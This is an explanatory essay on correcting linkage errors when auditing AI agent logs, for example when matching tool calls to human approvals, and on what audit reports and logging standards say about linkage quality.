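Some false links describe events that can't have happened. In hospital data, one patient might appear to be admitted to two hospitals in different parts of the country on the same day. In an agent audit, a refund might be linked to an approval that a manager gave after the money had been sent. Doidge and Harron call such links the "tip of the iceberg" because most false links look plausible.

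An auditor who knows what share of false links would look impossible can estimate the total number of false links from the number of impossible ones. Suppose the rule accepts approvals from ten minutes before a call to ten minutes after it, and 50 links are to approvals made after the call. If false links are equally likely to fall on either side, about 50 more are among the links to earlier approvals. This estimate is too high if managers sometimes approve refunds retroactively or the clocks are out of sync. Finding no impossible links is weak evidence that the links are correct, because whoever linked the files may have already removed the impossible ones.

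Extra links are more informative. If a call can have only one approval, a call with two links has at least one false link. Blakely and Salmond (2002) used such duplicates to estimate the errors in links between census and death records. As Dasylva and colleagues describe it, their model adds two parts. A record links to its true partner with probability p, and it also gets some number of false links, with an average of μ. In a large file, the number of false links roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Therefore

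mean number of links = p + μ

variance = p(1 − p) + μ

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p², so

p = √(mean − variance)

Suppose an auditor links every call to every approval that scores above the threshold, with these results for 10,000 calls:

| Links per call | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 905 | 8,234 | 819 | 41 | 1 |

The mean is 1.00 and the variance is 0.19, so p = 0.9 and μ = 0.1. About 9,000 of the 10,000 links are correct. Counting only the links beyond the first for each call would have found 904 false links instead of about 1,000, because it misses the first link of a call that has no correct link.

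If unapproved calls get false links at the same rate as other calls, then b, the chance that an unapproved call has at least one false link, is 1 − e^(−μ), or 9.5%. The method can't give a, because p = 0.9 could mean that the linkage missed 10% of the approvals, that 10% of the calls had no approval, or some of both.

The method also assumes that every call attracts false links at the same rate, which bursts of activity would violate. Suppose 10% of the calls come in bursts and have one false link each on average, while the others have none. The average is still 0.1, but the variance rises to 0.28 and the formula gives μ = 0.15, 50% above the true value. If 1% of the calls had ten false links each on average, the variance would be larger than the mean and the formula would have no solution. Dasylva and colleagues point out the same problem in linking people by name, since common names attract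 more false links than rare ones.

The later paper *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues, 2019) therefore assumes that records fall into several classes, each with its own p and μ. An algorithm estimates the size and rates of each class from the number of links per record, without hand checks and without assuming that the matching fields err independently. The model also gives the chance of error for a single record. In the example above, if a call has exactly one link, that link has a 98.9% chance of being correct.

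These models require the software to evaluate each pair separately, so the auditor has to count the links before applying a one-to-one rule. The estimate therefore includes any false links that the rule later removes. Dasylva and colleagues (2024) extend the model to two incomplete files, which is closer to linking calls with approvals. To tell missed links from records that have no match in the other file, the auditor must either link with very high recall or model how the fields agree in true matches.

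### Comparing linked with unlinked records

Missed links are easiest to count when every record should have a partner. If all tool calls pass through the gateway and 3% of trace entries don't link to a gateway record, the linkage missed at least 3% of the matches. The true share is higher if some of the links are false.

For approvals, the auditor can compare calls that have complete fields with calls that don't. Suppose 97% of the calls with full arguments link to an approval, compared with 80% of those with blanked-out arguments. If people approved both kinds equally often, linkage error explains the 17-point gap. The comparison is misleading if the company blanks out sensitive calls and also enforces approvals more strictly for them.

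Comparing the records can also show which kinds a good linkage gets wrong. In the maternity data, multiple births made up 2.7% of the correctly linked babies, 10.4% of the unlinked ones and 19.7% of those linked to the wrong mother. Parallel calls from one agent could cause similar errors, since they share a time and an account much as twins share a birthday and a hospital. Harron and colleagues recommend measuring such gaps by the standardized difference, which is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. They treat 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large. A p-value is little help because in large files even a trivial gap is statistically significant. For multiple births, the standardized difference between the falsely and correctly linked babies was 0.6.

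### Agreement on an unused field

If both files contain a field that the linkage did not use, the auditor can estimate precision from how often linked records agree on it. Konitzer and Rothschild (2026), in *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality*, did this for two companies that link people's records to their mobile devices for advertisers. The data are from 2019–20, when a polling firm associated with both researchers hired the companies to link voter records to devices. Vendor A found devices for 65% of the voters, the kind of figure such companies advertise.

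The polling firm had also surveyed people through their devices, so the researchers could compare the age bracket and gender in the survey with those in the voter file. Age bracket and gender both matched in 21.8% of 119 links from Vendor A and in 23.6% of the links that Vendor B had labeled as identifying an individual.

Some of these agreements are coincidences. If q is the share of links that are correct and c is the chance that the wrong person agrees, then

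observed agreement = q + (1 − q)c

q = (observed agreement − c) / (1 − c)

With five age brackets and two genders, c is about 10%. This gives a precision of about 13% for Vendor A and 15% for Vendor B.

The estimates are fairly robust. Pairing survey respondents with voters at random gave a chance agreement of 9.1% to 9.4%. If 10% of the correct links disagreed because of data errors, precision would still be only 15% and 17%. The estimates depend more on whom the false links point to. If they often point to family members, c could be higher or lower than 10%, and if c were 21.8%, the implied precision for Vendor A would be zero. Vendor A's sample was also small, so the 95% interval for its agreement rate runs from 15% to 30%, which corresponds to a precision of about 6% to 22%. Konitzer and Rothschild say that their results don't establish how well current products work.

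The problem arose partly because the vendors returned many links per record. Vendor B linked each device to 7.9 voters on average, so if every device had one owner, at most about one in eight of Vendor B's links could be right.

An agent auditor could link refunds to approvals by time and type, then check whether the amounts agree. Suppose they agree in 95% of the links, and unrelated refunds have the same amount 2% of the time. The formula gives a precision of 94.9%. But false links often involve a retry or a similar refund in the same batch, so their amounts are more likely to agree. If half of the false links agree on the amount, precision is 90%. Both figures are for a linkage that ignores amounts, which is probably worse than the auditor's final linkage.

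### How uncertain the corrected rate is

In the invented deployment, the audit reports an unapproved-action rate of 3.87% for 100,000 calls, while the true rate is 1%. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of 3.75% to 3.99%. This interval is narrow because the audit covers so many calls, but it does not account for linkage error and lies well above the true rate.

Now suppose the auditor has 500 labeled calls that people had approved, and the linkage fails to link 15 of them. The estimate of a is 3%, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 4.9%. Keeping b at 10%, the auditor can put both ends of the interval into the correction formula:

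| Labeled approved calls | Interval for a | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8% to 4.9% | 0% to 2.3% |
| 12,400 | 2.7% to 3.3% | 0.7% to 1.3% |

With 500 labeled calls, the lower end of the interval is −1.2%, so the auditor can't rule out that people approved every call. Estimating a to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 12,400 labeled calls. Auditing more unlabeled calls would barely help, because the labeled sample accounts for over 99% of the uncertainty.

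The auditor needs far fewer labeled calls to estimate b. If ten of 100 unapproved test calls link to an approval, the interval for b is 5.5% to 17.4%. With a at 3%, the corrected rate then varies only from 0.95% to 1.09%.

If labeling takes a lot of work, it makes more sense to check the flagged calls. Suppose an investigator takes a random 500 of the 3,870 flagged calls and finds that 116 of them, or 23%, really had no approval. The 95% interval for that share is 20% to 27%. Multiplying by 3.87% and dividing by 1 − b gives an interval of 0.8% to 1.2% for the true rate. This takes as much checking as the first row of the table, but the interval is about a seventh as wide, and the auditor doesn't need to know a. The investigator needs evidence from outside the logs, such as the manager's own account, because another search of the same records could miss the same approvals.

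All these intervals assume that errors are independent. If the 500 labeled calls come from 50 sessions of ten calls each, and the linkage tends to miss either all the approvals in a session or none, the sample carries about as much information as 50 independent calls. The interval for a is then about three times as wide. None of the intervals accounts for the bias that arises if the labeled calls were easier to link than the rest.

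### Repeating the analysis over several linkages

An auditor who has the original logs can also link them in several ways and compare the results. The simplest way is to change the threshold, as Harron and colleagues did when they repeated the maternity linkage with a minimum score of 45 instead of 20. This takes little effort, but the results are hard to interpret because missed and false links can offset each other. The comparison shows how much the results depend on the threshold, but not which result is right.

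Bayesian linkage produces the alternatives from a statistical model. *Regression Analysis After Bipartite Bayesian Record Linkage* (Hu and Reiter, 2025) uses a version that starts with a rough set of links. The software takes one record at a time and either draws a new partner for it from the candidates that are still free or leaves it unlinked. It is more likely to draw candidates with better scores. After going through all the records, it uses the current links to update its estimates of how often each field agrees for matches and for other pairs, then repeats the process. After the early rounds, each round gives one plausible set of links.

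The auditor computes the safety figure for each set and combines the results using rules that the statistician Donald Rubin developed for missing data. With M sets of links,

combined estimate = average of the M estimates

variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/M) × variance between the estimates

Suppose five linkages of the invented deployment give unapproved-action rates of 3.5%, 3.8%, 3.9%, 4.0% and 4.2%. The average is 3.9%. The standard error rises from 0.06 percentage points for a single linkage to 0.29, and the 95% interval is 3.1% to 4.7%. This interval reflects the uncertainty better than 3.75% to 3.99%, but it still doesn't contain the true rate. The five linkages differ only where the model's matches were uncertain, so any match that blocking excluded is missing from all five.

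Hu and Reiter found a similar problem in simulations with two files of 500 records. In one case, the records contained many errors and half had a partner in the other file. They fitted a regression to each plausible linkage and combined the results. The 90% intervals contained the true slope only 40% of the time, because false links had flattened the slope across the linkages. Adding a mixture model like the one described earlier brought coverage close to 90%. But when x and y were only weakly related, the estimates from the mixture model could be less accurate than those from the simpler method, and the mixture model needed some links known to be correct.

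The match probabilities can also be wrong. Doidge (2019), in *An instrumental variable approach to estimation of match probabilities or precision*, notes that match scores are good for ranking candidates but don't give absolute probabilities. The retries in the earlier scoring example show the problem. A one-to-one rule would stop the software from linking both attempts to the same record, but the probabilities the model assigns to other pairs could still be too high.

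Computing time limits Bayesian linkage too. Hu and Reiter ran 1,000 rounds for each simulated pair of files, and a company's logs may be hundreds of times as long. The newer methods they mention can handle millions of records but gain speed by relaxing the one-to-one rule, which an audit of single-use approvals needs.

Another design estimates the links and the safety figure together. Kamat and Gutman explain that this can improve the links, because the software can use relationships between the variables under study. If large refunds usually take longer to approve, for example, the size of a refund helps to identify its approval. But this is risky in an audit. If the model has learned that people nearly always approve large refunds, it will tend to match an approval to a large refund that never had one, which would hide the violations the audit is meant to find.

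Another option takes less work. It leaves uncertain links unresolved and fills in only the value the auditor needs. *Assessing data linkage quality* calls this prior-informed imputation. If a call's best candidate approval has a high score, most of the repeated datasets count the call as approved. If the score is low, the result depends more on how often people approved similar calls whose links are certain. The method therefore requires a set of certain links. Kamat and Gutman also warn of substantial bias if linkage errors are related to the missing value in ways the other variables don't explain.

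### Bounds when the error rates are unknown

An auditor without a labeled sample can still work out the best and worst cases. In a linked study of children with Down's syndrome, researchers chose plausible ranges for the number of missed links, the number of false links and the share of false links that joined similar records. They then checked how much their results changed across those ranges.

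For the invented deployment, suppose the auditor is confident that a is between 1% and 5% and that b is between 0% and 50%. The highest a and the lowest b give a negative rate, so the lower bound is zero. The lowest a and the highest b give an upper bound of 5.9%. The calculation takes minutes, but the bounds are only as reliable as the ranges. If the auditor had assumed that a was between 3.5% and 5%, the upper bound would have been 0.8%, which is below the true rate.

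Two extreme linkages can give bounds without any such ranges. A rule strict enough to make no false links leaves every unapproved call unlinked, so the share of unlinked calls is an upper bound on the true rate. If the rule also left 18.8% of the approved calls unlinked, that bound would be 19.6%. A rule loose enough to miss no approvals leaves only unapproved calls unlinked, so the share of unlinked calls is a lower bound. If that rule linked 99% of the unapproved calls to some approval, the bound would be 0.01%. The true rate of 1% is between the two, but so is almost any rate a company might plausibly have. Confirmed violations can raise the lower bound. Once the investigator has established that 116 calls had no approval, the true rate is at least 0.12%, whatever the linkage errors are.

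## What an audit should report about its links

An audit of the invented deployment could report only that "3.87% of state-changing calls had no approval." Readers wouldn't know that fewer than a quarter of the flagged calls were real violations, or that the auditor had matched the records without a shared identifier. Medical researchers and statistics offices have written guidance on what to disclose about linked data. Proposals and laws on agent logs are newer and deal mostly with what a system should record.

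### Guidance for linked data

Gilbert, Lafferty and colleagues (2017) wrote the most detailed guidance, *GUILD*, with experts from British government data providers. It divides the work among the people who supply the data, link it, analyze it and write up the results.

- **Data providers** should state which population each file covers, how many records it contains, and how they collected, checked and updated the identifying fields.
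- **Linkers** should describe the cleaning, the blocking and the linkage rule, count the linked and unlinked records in each file, and compare the two groups. They should pass on a score or rule number for each link. They should also estimate the linkage error rates and explain how they did so.
- **Analysts** should explain how they allowed for linkage error and how much the results change under other assumptions.

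These people have to share information because they often see different fields. To protect privacy, linkers commonly see names and dates of birth but not medical data. Babies who die in their first day or two may not have a name or health-service number yet, so they may link to their mothers less often. The linkers can't notice this because they don't see who died. An analyst unaware of it will underestimate infant mortality. A hospital with poor identifiers will appear to have few readmissions, because its patients' later stays don't link to their earlier ones. An agent vendor whose logs are hard to link to harm reports would look safer for the same reason.

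Gilbert and colleagues don't present their guidance as a minimum standard or a checklist. The usual checklist for studies of routine health data comes from Benchimol, Smeeth and colleagues (2015), in *The REporting of studies Conducted using Observational Routinely-collected health Data (RECORD) Statement*. They ask authors to mention any database linkage in the title or abstract, to consider a flow diagram with the number of people linked at each stage, and to describe how linkage affected who was included. They also ask for the methods used to link the data and to evaluate the quality of the linkage, but an author could meet that item without giving an error rate. In the explanation printed with the checklist, they tell authors to report linkage error.

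The linkage policy of the UK's national statistics office, the ONS, has the strictest wording. ONS staff, and outsiders who link data on its systems, must assess each linkage project separately and always report estimates of precision and recall. The policy also warns that linking more datasets in sequence can reduce quality. If an auditor joins the trace to the gateway log and then to the approvals, with 95% recall at each step and independent errors, about 90% of the calls will link correctly at both steps.

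The ONS doesn't accept match rates as a measure of quality. ADR UK, a British programme for research on government data, wants linkage services to explain the match rate to users along with precision, recall and bias. An audit can satisfy both by presenting the match rate only as a measure of how much it linked. The term is also ambiguous, so an audit should define it or avoid it. *Data Integration Projects*, guidance from the Australian government, uses "match rate" for sensitivity (recall), while Harron and colleagues use it for the share of records that received any link.

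A single combined score isn't a good substitute either. *Quality assessment in data linkage* (Doidge, Christen and Harron) advises against the F-measure, a commonly used average of precision and recall. It also shows three ways of grouping the same records that have identical match rates, precision and recall but put different records together. An audit that counts sessions therefore also has to report splitting and merging.

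People may not follow published guidance. Linaker, Maizey and colleagues (2026), who describe a new ONS quality-checking tool in *QUAIL*, write that people seldom adopt standardized methods for checking linkage. Monchka and colleagues were still calling for more transparent reporting in 2026, more than a decade after the first guidelines.

### What proposals and rules for agent logs require

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card", a short disclosure for any agent system. It has six questions:

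1. What actions does the system record?
2. Which phases of a run does the record cover?
3. Which policies can software check from the record?
4. How far back does the chain of responsibility go?
5. What protects the record from changes?
6. What happens when logs are missing or detached?

None of the questions covers how often an auditor joins records wrongly. That fits most naturally under the last question. In the example card for Aegis, a firewall that intercepts tool calls, the answer to the last question is that the system has no built-in recovery and depends on external evidence.

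Answering the other questions well doesn't make linkage errors less likely. Aegis signs its records and chains them together so that later changes are detectable, which adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. An auditor can use a signature to confirm that nobody altered an approval, but not to determine which of two identical refunds the manager meant to approve.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard, and it expires in February 2027. Every record would contain an agent identifier, which should survive restarts, and a session identifier, so auditors wouldn't have to rebuild sessions from pauses and prompts. Every record would also have a unique identifier, but it would identify the record rather than the call, so if the agent and the gateway both logged a refund, their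 records would have different identifiers. The session identifier would narrow the possible matches, but matching the records in a session with 20 similar refunds would still require a call number in the details of each record.

The draft requires high-risk systems to write a record before every action that changes something outside the agent, showing whether the action was authorized. This would make approvals easier to find. But if the system also writes a record after the action, an auditor who counts records will count the same action twice. A "success" in the earlier record means the action could go ahead, but doesn't by itself show whether a person or a standing rule allowed it.

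The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its logging rule is general. Article 12, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after its release and monitoring its operation. The article doesn't require different systems to share an identifier. A customer-service agent that only issues refunds probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

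The article doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before these dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

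Companies also lack an official standard for how to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonized standards for high-risk systems, and it concerns quality management. Sharif's draft is out of date on the law. It still gives August 2026 as the starting date and describes Article 12 as requiring logs to follow recognized standards, a requirement that isn't in the adopted text.

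| Document | Status | Does it ask for linkage error rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Gilbert and colleagues | Voluntary guidance | Yes, from linkers |
| Benchimol and colleagues | Reporting checklist | In the explanation, but not in the wording of the item |
| ONS | Internal policy | Yes, always |
| Nian and colleagues | Proposal | No |
| Sharif | Individual draft | Not in the fields common to all records |
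| Article 12 | Law, from December 2027 | No |

The lower half of the table is unsurprising, because those three documents cover how to make logs, and linkage error arises only when someone joins logs. But a company could follow all three and still publish an unapproved-action rate almost four times too high.

### A minimum report

The following list combines the guidance for linked data with the problems specific to agent logs. It is not a published standard, and nobody has tested it on a real audit. The entries describe the invented deployment, with a matching rule and sample results added to complete the example. Ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals.

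| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Coverage of each log | The gateway log has 125,000 state-changing calls for the month and no gaps in its request numbers. The approval system covers agents and human staff. Calls that bypass the gateway are outside the audit. |
| Unit counted | One state-changing call. A batch counts as one call, and a retry counts as part of the original call. |
| Calls exempt from approval | 25,000 under a standing rule, removed before linking |
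| Matching fields and window | Type of action and amount, with the approval at most ten minutes before the call |
| Several candidates | At most one approval per call, chosen to give the highest total score |
| Linked and unlinked calls | 96,130 linked and 3,870 unlinked |
| Recall | 95.0% (92.7% to 96.6%), from 500 approved calls with known partners |
| Precision | 97.8% (96.1% to 98.8%), from 500 links checked with managers |
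| Approved calls left unlinked | 3.0% (1.8% to 4.9%), from the same 500 approved calls |
| Unapproved calls given a link | 10% (5.5% to 17.4%), from 100 test calls |
| Treatment of unlinked calls | Labeled "no approval found". Of 500 checked, 116 had no approval and 384 had one. The other 3,370 are unchecked. |
| Unapproved-action rate | 1.0% (0.8% to 1.2%) after the checks and correction, and 3.87% before |
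| Rate under other linkage rules, uncorrected | 19.6% with exact matching and 1.1% with a looser threshold |

Besides the precision and recall that the ONS requires, the report needs the two error rates that determine the unapproved-action rate, because precision and recall don't determine it. It also needs the result of checking the flagged calls. For an incident rate, the corresponding error rates are the share of real incidents missed and the share of harmless calls linked to a harm report.

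The recall estimate comes from calls with known partners because manual reviewers rarely find missed links. Doidge and colleagues explain that reviewers usually see only the pairs that software has linked or almost linked. A true match with several missing fields stays hidden among the enormous number of non-matching pairs.

The report should also break down the error rates by any group of records that might link differently. For example, if 50 of the 500 approved calls had their arguments blanked out, the auditor couldn't compare amounts for those calls.

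| Calls | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| With full arguments | 97.3% (95.4% to 98.5%) | 98.3% (96.6% to 99.1%) |
| With arguments blanked out | 74% (60% to 84%) | 93% (81% to 97%) |

If 10 of the 50 approved calls with blanked-out arguments had no link, compared with 5 of the other 450, those 50 calls would make up a tenth of the approved calls but account for two thirds of the false flags. This gap would also distort comparisons between teams that blank out arguments to different degrees.

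The last row of the main table is a test of the linkage and shouldn't be read as a range for the true rate. Doidge and colleagues warn that results from several thresholds may not include the true value, and here the true rate of 1% is just below the lowest figure. A better comparison corrects each rate with error rates measured under the rule that produced it. All three corrected rates should then agree within their uncertainty. If they don't, something is probably wrong with the labeled sample.

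An audit that counts sessions should explain how it grouped calls and estimate how many sessions it split or merged. An audit that estimates unrecorded actions should show that its logs meet the conditions the estimate requires. If privacy rules allow, the auditor should also release the links with their scores, including uncertain links the audit rejected, so that another analyst can try a different threshold. Doidge and colleagues say that such scores generally don't identify anyone.

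### Giving each call a shared identifier

Most of this effort would be unnecessary if every system logged the same identifier for the same call. Future deployments should do this where possible, because even a good statistical correction leaves the auditor unsure which calls had no approval. The technology already exists, although identifying both the call and the people behind it takes two separate parts.

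The usual way to identify a call is Trace Context, a web standard for passing identifiers between programs. The agent's software creates a long random number for the whole task and a shorter one for the refund step, and sends both in a header with the request. The gateway logs both numbers, then forwards the task number with its own new step number. If the payment service logs what it receives, an auditor can use these numbers to trace the refund back to the call that requested it.

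An auditor has to match tool calls to approvals by step number as well as task number. Tasks in *TraceLab* average about 11 tool calls. If each call had its own approval, matching on the task number alone would produce 121 pairs for a task of that size, and only 11 of them would be correct.

A delegation credential identifies the agent that made a call and the user it acted for. A login server issues the credential after the agent presents proof of its own identity and the user's permission. A service that logs this credential can record that agent 12 issued the refund on behalf of a particular employee. In the earlier example of a shared account, the auditor could then separate the agent's changes from the developer's. But an agent can make hundreds of calls with one credential, so the credential doesn't identify the individual call. Nian and colleagues make a related criticism of one proposal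 for such credentials, which they say covers only the moment of authorization, not the rest of the run.

Support for both is incomplete. Messages in the Model Context Protocol can carry trace identifiers in a metadata field, but the software on both sides has to send and log them. Claude Code's trace header and AWS's method of adding a user's identity to a shared role both depend on settings, as described earlier. The approval system is probably the hardest to include, because it has to keep the call's identifier while a manager decides, which may take hours, and the agent has to use the same identifier when the call runs.

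Partial adoption of a shared identifier can leave much of the error in place. Suppose 90% of the invented company's calls carried the identifier and linked perfectly, but the other 10% were the hardest to link, and 21% of the approved calls among them stayed unlinked. The auditor would still wrongly flag about 2,080 approved calls, twice the number of real violations. The reported violation rate would fall only from 3.87% to about 3.1%.

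An identifier also loses its value at several points even when a company adopts it everywhere:

- **Other organizations.** An outside payment firm may discard the header or start a new trace for security reasons. Nian and colleagues list the question of how several parties could reach a joint verdict from their partial records as an open research problem.
- **Old logs.** Nobody can add an identifier to last year's calls with certainty, so an audit of them still has to link the records statistically.
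- **Retries and duplicates.** Sharif's draft requires software to flag a record identifier that appears twice in a session, which would catch a line logged twice. It wouldn't catch a retry that has a new record identifier. To tell the two apart, a system needs one number that stays the same for every attempt at a call and another that changes with each attempt. In the earlier example of ten refunds paid twice, the auditor would then see two successful attempts at the same call.
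- **Changed requests.** If a manager approves a refund of $40 and the agent then sends $400 under the same identifier, the link is correct but the approval doesn't cover what happened. The auditor still has to compare the contents.

A shared identifier therefore simplifies most of the entries in the minimum report but doesn't remove the need for it. The auditor can list the share of calls that had an identifier, the number that failed to join, and the error rates for the remainder. The calls with identifiers can also provide the labeled sample described earlier.

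### Costs in privacy and labeling

Anyone with access to the logs can track a customer using the same identifier that an auditor uses to follow a refund through five systems. The ONS treats every linked file as a new dataset whose sensitivity must be assessed separately, because combining files can reveal facts about a person's finances or health. If an agent's credential names the employee using it, every service the agent contacts logs that employee's identity. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with laws limiting the collection of personal data, but leave the solution to future work.

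Sharif's draft offers some protection by suggesting a role or pseudonym for the person who overrides an agent and by replacing inputs and outputs with hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from the original text. But hashing makes records harder to link. The inputs "40.00" and "4000 cents" have unrelated hashes, so an auditor can't convert them to the same unit and compare them. Hashing can also be weak protection for short inputs. If the input is an amount below $1,000, anyone can compute all 100,000 possible hashes and find the match.

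Privacy measures can also make linkage errors harder to measure. Gilbert and colleagues call it controversial to replace identifying details with artificial codes before linkage, because this makes it difficult to find errors related to particular names or dates. The ONS says the data's owner must provide a subset with the identifying details before anyone can check a linkage of such data. For an agent audit, a company could similarly keep full arguments for a small random sample of calls, under tighter access rules, and hash the arguments of the rest.

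The minimum report above relies on 1,000 hand checks, 500 on links and 500 on flagged calls. At five minutes each, the checks take about 83 hours, and much of that work falls on the managers who gave the approvals. The tool that Linaker and colleagues describe is meant to help choose and draw such samples and calculate the intervals, but a person still has to decide whether each link is right.

The ONS allows the effort to depend on how people will use the data, and a small internal audit may not justify two weeks of checking. An auditor who can check only one sample should choose flagged calls, because they give a more precise rate for the same amount of work. The report should then list precision and recall as "not estimated", so that readers don't take the number of linked calls as evidence that the links are right.
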